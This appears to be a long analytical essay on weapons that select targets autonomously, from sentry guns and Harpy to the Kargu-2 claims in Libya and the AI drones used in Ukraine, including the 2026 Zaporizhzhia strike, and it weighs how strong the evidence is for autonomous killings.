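The Israeli company Rafael built the Sentry Tech gun for the Gaza border, where the army mounted it on pillboxes. Its sensors alert an operator in a distant control room, who looks at the target through cameras, can issue a warning, and decides whether to fire. When someone at the ICRC meeting asked whether the gun could also fire by itself, the speaker answered that it was "only used to fire by remote control". That describes how Israel used the gun but doesn't settle whether it could fire by itself. In 2007 Israeli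 officials told the trade press that a person would have to stay in the loop at least in the initial phases, which suggested that some of them wanted to drop this requirement later. No confirmed case of the gun firing on its own has become public.

A remotely controlled gun is useless if it loses contact with its operator. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its drones disabled remote guns along the fence and the communication towers that served them. Explosives dropped on a gun would have disabled it even if it could fire automatically, and a gun that can't tell an attacker from a fleeing villager would have been dangerous on a day when both were near the fence. Some people will still take the attack as a reason to let such guns fire alone.

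### Why border guns drew more protest

Phalanx has killed at least one person and has routinely fired without approval, whereas no confirmed report shows a sentry gun firing without approval. Campaigners and journalists have still worried much more about sentry guns, mainly because Phalanx is meant to hit missiles and sentry guns are meant to hit people, who may be civilians or may surrender. A sentry gun can't distinguish a civilian from a soldier, and even one that recognises raised arms may not recognise a person too badly wounded to raise them.

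Operators of sentry guns also have more time to decide. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to a missile, whereas someone walking towards a Super aEgis II from 3 km away would take more than half an hour to reach it. A person who appears close to the fence leaves less time, but usually enough for an operator to look at a screen. Automating these guns mainly spares soldiers long, tedious watches, and it can do that without letting the guns fire automatically.

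At the ICRC meeting, one participant argued that weapons such as C-RAM are directed against objects and so should not count as "lethal". Proposals to exempt defensive systems, or to ban autonomous weapons that target people, rely on a similar distinction. This distinction describes the intended target well, but a weapon directed at an object killed the officer on the Iwo Jima. The distinction is also less clear when Phalanx fires at boats and helicopters, which usually carry people.

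Some lawyers defend the use of a fully automatic sentry gun where no civilians could reasonably be expected, such as in the Demilitarized Zone, because its inability to recognise civilians would not matter there. Others consider automatic fire at people unlawful anywhere, because the gun can't judge proportionality. The first group is right that the surroundings matter, but their argument depends on the area staying empty. Defectors and lost civilians sometimes cross borders, and a deserting soldier may be trying to surrender.

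Bode and Watts think the lack of concern about air-defence weapons is a problem. They argue that decades of use have made a smaller human role seem normal, even though governments never openly decided that it was acceptable. The routine acceptance of Phalanx gives their argument some support. The history of the Super aEgis II suggests that the argument has limits, since DODAAM offered customers a gun that could fire at people by itself and the customers asked for a way to prevent this.

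## Who picks the target when a missile searches for one?

A Phalanx or a sentry gun stays where its crew put it and waits for a target to come within range. A missile that searches for its target flies out of its operator's sight, sometimes for hundreds of kilometres, and may attack something the operator did not know was there.

### A chosen target or a chosen area

Suppose a pilot sees a tank on a cockpit screen, points a laser at it and fires a missile that steers towards the reflected light. The pilot has chosen the target, and the missile does not turn towards a second tank that drives past. Now suppose the pilot knows only that enemy tanks use a certain valley, and fires a missile that flies there, switches on its own radar and attacks the first object that matches its target profile. The pilot has chosen a place and a type of vehicle, but which tank the missile hits depends on what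 its radar detects first.

Many missiles fall between these two. The ICRC's 2016 record lists air-to-air, air-to-surface, cruise and anti-ship missiles that fly to a set location and then find a target with their own sensors. Such an air-to-air missile usually pursues an aircraft that the pilot has already seen on radar, so it only has to search for where that aircraft has moved since launch. The search matters more when the area is large enough to contain several matching objects, or a matching object that nobody has reported.

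Heather Roff, a researcher who surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms exporters, told the ICRC meeting that "selection" in such weapons may be better thought of as "detection". The weapons recognise what is in their library and can't set their own goals. That describes the software fairly, but if two radars match the library and the weapon attacks one of them, no person has chosen between them. Roff made a similar point about future combinations of unmanned weapons, whose commander would choose the battlespace without knowing which targets in it the weapons would destroy.

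### How Harpy hunts a radar

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Radar crews had learned to protect themselves by transmitting only briefly. A fast radar-homing missile such as the American HARM is in the air for only minutes and has no signal to follow if the radar goes silent. Harpy is a slow, 135 kg drone that can wait for the crew to switch the radar back on. Flight Daily News reported in June 2005 that Harpy would attack any hostile radar that started transmitting nearby.

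The law professor Aurel Sari sets out the sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and Flight International gave a similar account in January 2005:

1. Designers and operators decide which radars count as hostile, store their signatures in a library and set how close a match must be. Operators also choose the area to search.
2. A crew launches Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship. It flies to the area and circles.
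3. Its receiver picks up radar emissions, and its computer compares them with the library.
4. If one matches, Harpy dives on the source and detonates a 32 kg warhead.
5. If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, Harpy aborts the attack and can go back to circling.

Harpy has a range of about 500 km and cruises at roughly 185 km/h, so it can fly for about 2 hours and 40 minutes, including the flight to the search area. Newer versions can stay up longer. The person who launches it knows only some details of the attack.

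| Known at launch | Not known at launch |
|---|---|
| The area Harpy will search | Whether any radar there will transmit, and from where |
| The types of radar in its library | Which individual radar it will attack |
| How long it can stay in the air | When it will attack |
| That radars of these types are military | Who will be near the radar, and whether an ally is operating it |

Good intelligence can fill in some of the right-hand column, but IAI advertises that crews can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

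The last row matters most for safety. Civilian equipment rarely emits signals like those of air-defence radars, so Harpy is much less likely to mistake a civilian object for its target than a weapon that looks for trucks. But the signal identifies the type of radar, not its owner, and opposing armies often use the same Soviet-designed equipment. Radar-homing missiles can hit friendly forces even when the two sides use different equipment. Off North Vietnam in April 1972, American aircraft fired two Shrikes, an early missile of this kind, which struck the American warship Worden and killed a sailor. Harpy's receiver also can't detect a block of flats next to the radar.

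Harpy's ability to abort prevents a wasted dive and may spare people near a radar that has gone silent. But it is the radar's crew, not the person who launched the drone, who can stop the attack this way, by switching the radar off.

IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, still calls the drone a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI has a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy, but Sari and the aviation press describe the same behaviour. The brochure also claims success in combat but names no battle, so it gives outsiders no specific strike to examine. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded in 2017 that loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously, within an area, time and target category that people had set beforehand.

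### The dispute over China's Harpys

Harpy caused a serious quarrel between the United States and Israel in 2004 and 2005, which might look like an early argument about autonomous weapons. Shichor (2005) reports in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* that China bought about a hundred of the drones in the 1990s for $55–70 million. Israel told Washington about the sale, and American officials were unhappy but did not explicitly object.

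They grew more worried after Harpys appeared in a Chinese exercise opposite Taiwan in 2002. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2004 Report to Congress* (2004) described the drones as a significant threat to military command and surveillance sites on Taiwan and to American forces in the region. The commission raised them in a passage on Israeli arms sales and did not discuss whether a person chose the drones' targets.

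In 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of spare parts and informed Washington. Components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December, American officials believed that IAI was upgrading them, and they demanded that Israel stop the work and confiscate the parts, which belonged to China. Israel considered the work part of the original sale, while Washington saw it as a new deal that Israel should have reported.

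Accounts of the planned upgrade differ. Shichor thought it might include sensors able to find a radar after its crew had switched it off. Flight International reported that China's drones were to receive a datalink that would let ground forces assign them specific targets while they circled. If that report was right, the upgrade Washington opposed would have given people more control over each attack.

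The United States suspended cooperation with Israel on the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft, and on other projects. Reports of the settlement conflicted. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) reported in May that Washington had dropped its demand for confiscation on condition that the Harpy not be upgraded. A month later the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Israel would keep the parts and expected to compensate China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*.

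On 16 August 2005 the US and Israeli defence ministries announced an agreement to repair what they called their "technology security relationship". The United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005) reproduces their statement, which does not mention autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* reported a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the agreement gave the United States no veto over Israeli exports. Evron's *Between Beijing and Washington* (2013) describes stricter terms, under which Israel needed American approval for any defence export to China and for civilian goods with military uses. Israel passed a new export control law in 2007.

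The dispute was therefore about technology transfer and the military balance around Taiwan. Harpy contained no American subsystems, but American officials argued that the upgrade used technology they had shared with Israel. The agreement ended Israel's work on the drones but did not keep the design from China. In 2017 China exhibited the ASN-301, which *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition* (Rojkes Dombe, 2017) described as a near-copy of Harpy.

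### Harop's camera and its use in Nagorno-Karabakh

IAI's later Harop has a camera and a radio link. Its operator watches the video, picks a target during the flight and can call off the dive, whereas Harpy's operator has to make every decision before launch.

Sources disagree on whether Harop can also attack without an operator. According to the ICRC's 2016 background paper, it could select and attack targets either autonomously or by remote control, while Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* associates it with "man-in-the-loop" camera guidance. In *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI advertises that smaller drone as the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. If that is right, Harop can't home in on a radar as Harpy does, so it would need either an operator or software that recognises targets in the video.

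Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory the two sides had fought over since the late 1980s. In April 2016, one reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people. In the war of autumn 2020, Harops struck air-defence launchers, artillery and vehicles, and Azerbaijan published video filmed by drones.

Such video proves that pictures reached the ground, but not that a person picked the target or that the operator could still have turned the drone away. Tom Watts, who has catalogued loitering munitions from public sources, told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike (Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). The same difficulty affects the dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

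In the bus attack, an operator most likely chose the target, as is normal with Harop. A camera in the drone's nose would have shown the operator the bus but probably not who was inside. A link to an operator lets a person choose the target but doesn't ensure that they have enough information to choose well.

### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service in the early 1980s. It could fly about 460 km, far beyond the horizon of the ship or submarine that launched it, so another ship, an aircraft or some other source had to report the target's position. The missile flew to the reported area and searched it in a set pattern, using a radar seeker adapted from the shorter-range Harpoon missile and a receiver that could pick up ships' radar signals.

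Ships were difficult to target because they could move while the missile was in flight. At roughly 880 km/h, the Tomahawk took about 31 minutes to cover its full range. In that time a warship travelling at 30 knots could go 29 km in any direction, so it might be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres. If the report of its position was already half an hour old at launch, the circle grew to about 10,000 square kilometres.

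A merchant ship inside that circle could come into the seeker's view before the warship did. The navy tried to reduce this risk with a project called Outlaw Shark, which combined reports from many sources to predict where Soviet and neutral ships would be. Crews could then plan a route that avoided known merchant ships, but not unreported ones.

In December 1988 a Harpoon missile hit the wrong ship during a US Navy exercise near Hawaii. The Jagvivek, an Indian merchant ship, had left port without receiving the warning to mariners and strayed into the test range. The missile, fired by a Navy jet, locked on to the Jagvivek instead of the target a person had chosen. It killed a crew member, even though it carried only a dummy warhead.

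The navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the mid-1990s without ever firing one in combat, and converted some of the missiles to attack targets on land. Accounts of the withdrawal mainly cite officers' reluctance to fire a missile that might hit a neutral ship so far away, and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had removed the fleet the missile was meant to sink. The Soviet collapse might have been enough by itself, so the withdrawal is only modest evidence that the navy rejected this kind of weapon.

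The navy has since bought another long-range missile that searches near its target. A speaker at the ICRC meeting described the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, then in development, as highly autonomous in detecting, selecting and attacking targets. The Pentagon has classed it as semi-autonomous, reasoning that people choose the target before launch. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the missile may have to pick out the chosen ship from a group. Later Tomahawks have a datalink, so a crew can redirect them in flight.

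### Why Britain added a laser to Brimstone

Britain designed the Brimstone missile during and after the Cold War to stop columns of Soviet tanks, and the Royal Air Force brought it into service in 2005. The original version's radar uses very short wavelengths, which give a detailed echo. The aircraft's crew can set the area in which the missile may search. Once there, the missile compares the echoes with stored descriptions of armoured vehicles and attacks one that matches. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

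A crew could fire several Brimstones at a known column without deciding which missile would hit which vehicle. They could also fire at an area where they only expected tanks. The missile does the same thing in both cases, but the crew knows much less about the targets in the second.

The original Brimstone was of little use in Afghanistan because British rules of engagement required a person to designate the target. In 2008 the government ordered an urgent modification to several hundred missiles. The new version, Dual-Mode Brimstone, added a sensor that follows a laser. The pilot, another aircraft or soldiers on the ground could mark a particular vehicle with the laser, and the radar helped the missile hit the vehicle if it was moving.

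The change also had a practical reason. The Taliban had no tank columns and travelled on motorcycles and in pick-up trucks, as civilians did. A target library of armoured vehicles would not have helped against them, and adding pick-up trucks to it would have put civilians in the search area at risk. A person therefore had to choose the target for the missile to be useful as well as lawful.

The modified Brimstone kept its radar, and Britain did not give up the original radar-only mode. In September 2011, during the war in Libya, two Tornado jets reportedly used that mode to fire about two dozen Brimstones at a group of armoured vehicles in the desert, destroying seven or eight. The crews knew that the vehicles were there, and there was probably little civilian traffic nearby. They chose the group as the target and left the missiles to select individual vehicles within it.

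### How much control do armed forces want?

Brimstone is good evidence that an armed force may insist on choosing the target even when its weapon could choose it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that military personnel often doubt that autonomous systems are safe and reliable, and that some see certain autonomous functions as a threat to their professional ethos. Commanders also have practical reasons for caution, because a missile that hits the wrong ship is wasted and may bring another country into the war.

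But adding an operator link does not always indicate restraint. In the improved Harpy that Flight International described, a ground station or piloted aircraft would direct a group of circling drones to the most important targets first. This would have made the drones more effective as well as easier to control. Similarly, a cancelled weapon is not always evidence of moral doubt. Britain developed its own loitering munition, Fire Shadow, and planned to send it to Afghanistan in 2012. According to Watts, Britain called off the deployment because of concerns about technical reliability, and later cancelled the weapon at a reported loss of £95 million.

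Other purchases suggest the opposite. Turkey and India, like China, bought Harpy, and IAI lists several air forces as operating it. The Mini Harpy has a link to an operator, but IAI also offers it with "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets "of all types". That is a much broader range of targets than radars alone, and a camera is more likely than a radar receiver to confuse military and civilian objects.

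Armed forces seem to want control most when enemies and civilians look alike and a person has time to tell them apart. They give it up more readily when the target has a distinctive signature, or when an operator can't see the target or stay in contact with the weapon. Both these conditions and the software can change during a war. In 2016 the ICRC listed the American Switchblade as able to operate autonomously or by remote control, but its maker, AeroVironment, says that an operator must approve each strike and can call it off. Yet according to Watts, company officials have also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Jamming has cut many pilots in Ukraine off from their drones, which gives armed forces a strong reason to use this technology.

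## Has a drone killed people without a human choosing them?

The best-known claim that a drone killed people on its own concerns Libya in 2020 and rests on a short passage in a 548-page United Nations report. The evidence is much better for a case in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian drone that was probably selecting its own target killed three people near a petrol station in July 2026. But people had chosen the petrol station, and there is no sign that the drone was searching for human beings.

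### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

In early 2020 Khalifa Haftar's forces were besieging Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised government. Turkey supported the government, while the United Arab Emirates had supplied Haftar with air defences. On 27 March the government announced an offensive to push the besiegers back.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, described how Turkish weapons decided this campaign. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this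 a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The words "programmed" and "find" best support the claim that the attack was autonomous. Soldiers call a missile "fire and forget" if it follows a target that someone has already chosen, so "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 looks for its target after launch. "Programmed" is slightly stronger evidence than "able" would be, because it implies that somebody had set the drones up to work this way.

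However, the panel did not specify which mode the drones were in during any attack. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously or manually, so a pilot could have used one to chase a convoy. A drone may also need no data link because its operator has already picked a target for it to follow. The panel's use of "or" also makes it unclear whether Kargu-2s hit the convoys at all. The government's forces also had larger Turkish drones, such as the Bayraktar TB-2, which crews fly by remote control.

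The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The "significant casualties" in the next paragraph of its report were Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the armed drones and loitering munitions were defeating together. Soldiers may well have died in those vehicles, but the panel gave no death toll and did not separate the effects of the two types of drone.

The date is also uncertain. Press accounts usually give March 2020, apparently because the offensive began then. The panel did not date any Kargu-2 strike. According to its list of embargo violations, it identified the weapon's transfer to Libya on 27 May, which could have been long after the weapon was first used.

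It is also unclear how the panel knew about the programming, because that sentence has no footnote. A general note earlier in the account lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, published studies and social media commentary. Someone who had seen the drones' settings could have told the panel about them, or the panel could have inferred them from the manufacturer's advertising.

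### How the story became a first killing

Few people noticed the passage when the report came out in March 2021. The press took it up after the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article in late May by the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who treated an autonomous attack as a possibility. Some later articles were less careful. Aviation Week's headline, *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, presented an autonomous attack as an event, although the panel had described autonomy as a capability.

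The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* and Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* both kept the word "may", but the Live Science headline added deaths that the panel had not reported and the claim that there had been "no human input". The UN's name gave the story authority, although independent experts had written the report and the UN itself declined to comment, according to a New York Times article copied in the AI Incident Database.

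Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both observed that the panel had not established whether anyone died. The Verge made the same point in an article that the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook. But The Verge took the "significant casualties" to be Haftar's troops, when the panel was writing about air-defence systems.

STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But The Independent reported that the company had advertised machine-learning software that selects and engages targets, and groups of 20 drones working together. STM had reason to exaggerate the software's abilities when it was looking for buyers, and to play them down once people were calling the drone a killer robot. The two accounts could also both be true, because software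 can pick out a vehicle on a screen and still wait for an operator's command.

Kallenborn defended the interest in the case, telling Live Science that artificial intelligence was the potentially new element. Unlike Harpy, which recognises a radar by its signal, the Kargu-2 has to interpret camera images. Ulrike Franke, a researcher on military drones, told The Verge that it was unclear why the story had received so much attention, since armies had been using loitering munitions for years. They disagreed about whether such an attack would have been new. Neither had evidence that one took place, and none has become public since, so the Libyan case remains possible but unproved.

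### Terminal guidance

Many more claims have come from the war in Ukraine, but most are about drones that still need a person to choose the target. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by watching its camera over a radio link. Jammers near the target often break that link in the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, software can then finish the attack.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew it towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and selected the car on a monitor. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the moving car by itself.

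The software takes over for the last 500 metres. If the drone flies at 100 km/h, it covers that distance in 18 seconds, repeatedly finding the car in new camera images and correcting its course. If the link has failed and the people in the car try to surrender, nobody can call the drone off. But a person chose that car, much as a pilot chooses a vehicle by pointing a laser at it.

Russia does something similar on a much larger scale with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. The operator locks on to an object, and the software follows it as a moving patch of high contrast. The software does not identify whether the object is a tank, a bus or something else, so it could not have searched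 for a tank by itself.

A drone that searches for its own target must find one before terminal guidance can begin. Its operators give it a route or an area and a list of categories, such as "military truck" or "person". An object detector, a program trained on thousands of labelled images, marks each object it recognises in the camera's images with a category and a score for how well the object fits. The software ignores objects that score below a set threshold, picks one of the rest by a rule, such as the highest score, and follows it as in terminal guidance. If the threshold is 0.6 and the detector gives an army lorry a score of 0.7 as a "military truck" and a removal van 0.8, a drone that picks the highest score will attack the van.

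From the ground, the two kinds of attack look the same, because in both a drone with no working radio link turns towards a vehicle and hits it. The same hardware may also be able to carry out both. The Fourth Law's drone already recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that such software can be used to choose a target as well as to fly towards one. The head of the company's test team insisted that humans select the target for its drones. The test NPR watched was consistent with this, though a demonstration can't show how every unit uses the drone.

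### How good is the evidence from Ukraine?

Makers' claims are the weakest evidence, because companies want to sell drones. Official statements carry more weight when they are specific or embarrass the government that makes them. Recovered hardware shows what a drone could do, and an observed attack shows what it hit, but usually not who or what chose the target.

| Case | Grade of evidence | What it supports |
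|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout, 2023 | Maker's claim | A few attacks without an operator |
| Test near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | Maker's claim | Ten drones found and killed soldiers |
| Attack on Russian airfields, June 2025 | Official statement, observed attack | Software completed some attacks on parked aircraft |
| Lancet | Maker's claim, operator's account, observed attacks | Software helps to steer the final approach |
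| V2U, 2025 | Official statement, recovered hardware, observed attacks | The drone can select targets, and later versions have no link |
| Tests in Crimea, by July 2026 | Statement by a former minister | A drone chose targets without a radio link |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Official statement, recovered hardware, observed attack | The drone chose an object at a site that people had selected |

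### Ukrainian claims

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout quadcopter had already attacked Russian targets by itself on a small scale. Ukraine's defence ministry had approved the drone for service, but that does not show that units let it choose targets.

Another claim became public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. He said that after someone switched them to "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision.

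If this is true, it is the clearest case of drones choosing people and killing them. The claim is specific about the place, the number of drones and what they did, but it comes from someone in the industry and surfaced about two years after the event. Ukraine has not confirmed it. Official Ukrainian policy is weak evidence against it. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but that rule is hard to reconcile with the dozens of units that use terminal guidance.

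Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, has since acknowledged something similar. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), he described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Fedorov was in a position to know, and his admission fits poorly with Ukraine's official position. But he is enthusiastic about robotic warfare and named this drone as a weapon that might be worth joining a company to develop. He did not describe the targets, and nobody has reported deaths from these strikes.

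Several other Ukrainian "firsts" are not cases of a drone killing people without a human choosing them. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 small drones smuggled into the country in lorries. Ukraine's security service later said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along planned routes. Published video shows that operators watched through the cameras of at least some of the drones. People had chosen the airfields and the types of aircraft to attack, and the targets were parked bombers and other planes, so the software's role was close to terminal guidance.

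Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes groups of drones that coordinate and make tactical decisions among themselves. Deciding which drone strikes first, and when, is different from choosing the target. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that Ukrainian interceptors have destroyed Russia's Shahed attack drones under autonomous guidance in the Kharkiv region. Shaheds carry no crew, so the main danger to people from these interceptions is falling wreckage.

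### Lancet and V2U

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, has a reputation for autonomy that the evidence only partly supports. ZALA has claimed that improved Lancets can find weak points on a vehicle and hit fast-moving naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied video of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

A Lancet operator has described using a feature called "Ira" that, once switched on in the last phase, "takes over and does the job". This is credible testimony that the Lancet has terminal guidance. In the attacks that CSIS reconstructed, a reconnaissance drone found the target, people at a ground station selected it, and the station sent the target's position and picture to the Lancet.

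The V2U, a Russian drone, is a stronger candidate. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of it in June 2025, just as *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) was describing Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop AI drones. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the agency said the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots.

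Russia has used the V2U drone in combat in Ukraine. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites a Ukrainian specialist's estimate of 30 to 50 flights a day in May 2025, across three areas of the front. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that Russia used the drones in groups of two to about six.

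That same month, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route when they detected a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets and acted as a group. But V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still contained modems for the mobile phone network. An operator may therefore have seen the gathering and redirected the drones, which would have looked the same to an observer on the ground.

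V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them in flight. This makes the case for autonomy much stronger but doesn't prove it, because a drone without a link can also fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. CSIS reports that the V2U's computer runs a trained object detector, which would be of little use for hitting fixed coordinates. CSIS therefore reasonably concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. However, no published investigation ties one of the later V2Us to a particular death.

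The presence of a computer alone is much weaker evidence. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found an Nvidia Jetson in a Shahed-type drone and believed that it enabled target recognition and terminal guidance. The drone could also be using the same module to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented deaths so far are those of Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing all three.

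According to the Ukrainian officers and experts Kramer interviewed, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once close, it was meant to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. It never reached them because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to fly around a building near the station.

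Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, lists the Ukrainian investigators' reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas. The fatal drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This rules out a pilot steering by radio, but not a drone flying to fixed coordinates.

The onboard computer, a Jetson Orin that the Russians had not encrypted, is more informative. Investigators found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. They also said they had found code showing what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need such code, and neither would the standard Molniya, whose software follows whatever its operator has locked on to.

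Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths, and called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is surely better proof, since the module can run many kinds of software, but the public has only the investigators' description of it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, which doesn't establish what software they were running.

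The forensic team examined wreckage from the fatal strike and from others, but the two drones that the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed came from other attacks in the series. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The published evidence about that drone's software therefore depends partly on its resemblance to the others. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. Even so, the missing antennas, the radio silence and the list of target types make autonomous target selection the most likely explanation.

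It is less clear how much the drone's autonomy contributed to the deaths. People in the Russian forces chose a petrol station in a city, where they could expect civilians. The software selected, or was about to select, something to hit there. It apparently did not mistake Bubynets, Svirin or Karpii for a target. They died because the drone could not get past a building, and a bomb that missed the same petrol station might have killed them too. A pilot might have avoided the building, but a drone that reached the propane tanks could have killed more people.

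The headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), like some headlines about Libya, leaves out the human role in the attack. More accurately, a drone has probably killed people whom no human had individually chosen, while attacking a place that humans had chosen. This is consistent with experts' statement in August 2026 that nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Only the unconfirmed account from Chasiv Yar describes drones that searched for soldiers and killed them without a person's approval.

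More cases like the one in Zaporizhzhia are likely. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing these drones in the city since May, against recruitment centres as well as petrol stations.

### What would prove an autonomous killing

The most useful evidence would be the drone's flight log. It would need to show which mode the drone was in, when it last received a command, what objects it detected and which it selected as targets. Investigators would then have to match the log to the time and place of a death.

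Recovered software is the next best evidence. It can show that a drone was able to choose among targets, and which categories it would accept, but without a log it can't show that the drone did so on a particular flight. It can also leave unclear who chose the target. Operators who load a photograph of one particular propane tank for the drone to match have chosen that tank, but if they load only the category "propane tank", the drone may choose among several. A list of categories like the one the Ukrainian experts described suggests that the operators loaded only a category, but the mission file for that flight would show which they did.

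Operators could explain what they knew, what they selected and whether they could have called off the attack. Investigators would need to check that testimony against the data, since the Vincennes's crew sincerely remembered a descent that never happened. Radio recordings can help rule out a pilot, although some piloted drones also emit no radio signals because they are controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Video from another drone can show a weapon turning towards a person, but not what caused the turn.

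Outsiders seldom get the evidence that would show whether a person chose the target. An attack drone usually destroys its computer when it explodes. If it was flying without a link to its operator, there may also be no video or operator's record on the ground, according to Small Wars Journal. Wreckage near the front is dangerous to collect, and armed forces keep their software and their failures secret. The investigators of Flight 655 had access to the ship's tapes and crew, but after a drone strike one side usually has the wreckage while the other has the operators and the mission files.

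Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because the drones came down in a city that Ukraine controlled, some of them failed to explode, and the computer was not encrypted. At Chasiv Yar, the drones reportedly attacked soldiers on a contested front line, where any wreckage would have been much harder to recover. The lack of a confirmed case of a drone hunting people is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened. Encryption would make future cases even harder to confirm.

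## Do systems that only recommend targets belong among these cases?

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action, and people then order the strike with a separate weapon. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, carried a camera, a computer and an explosive in one airframe. Israel has used decision-support systems in Gaza, and the United States used one in its 2026 war on Iran. Critics argue that officers who approve recommendations within seconds have no more control over an attack than the crew of an automatic gun.

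### From stored data to an air strike

A typical system starts with information an intelligence service already holds, such as phone records, aerial images and earlier target lists. The software compares each person or building with examples that analysts have labelled, and gives each a score. Those that score above a threshold go on a list. A lower threshold makes the list longer and usually adds mistakes. Officers then decide whether to accept a recommended target, where and when to attack, and which weapon to use, and they estimate how many civilians the attack might kill.

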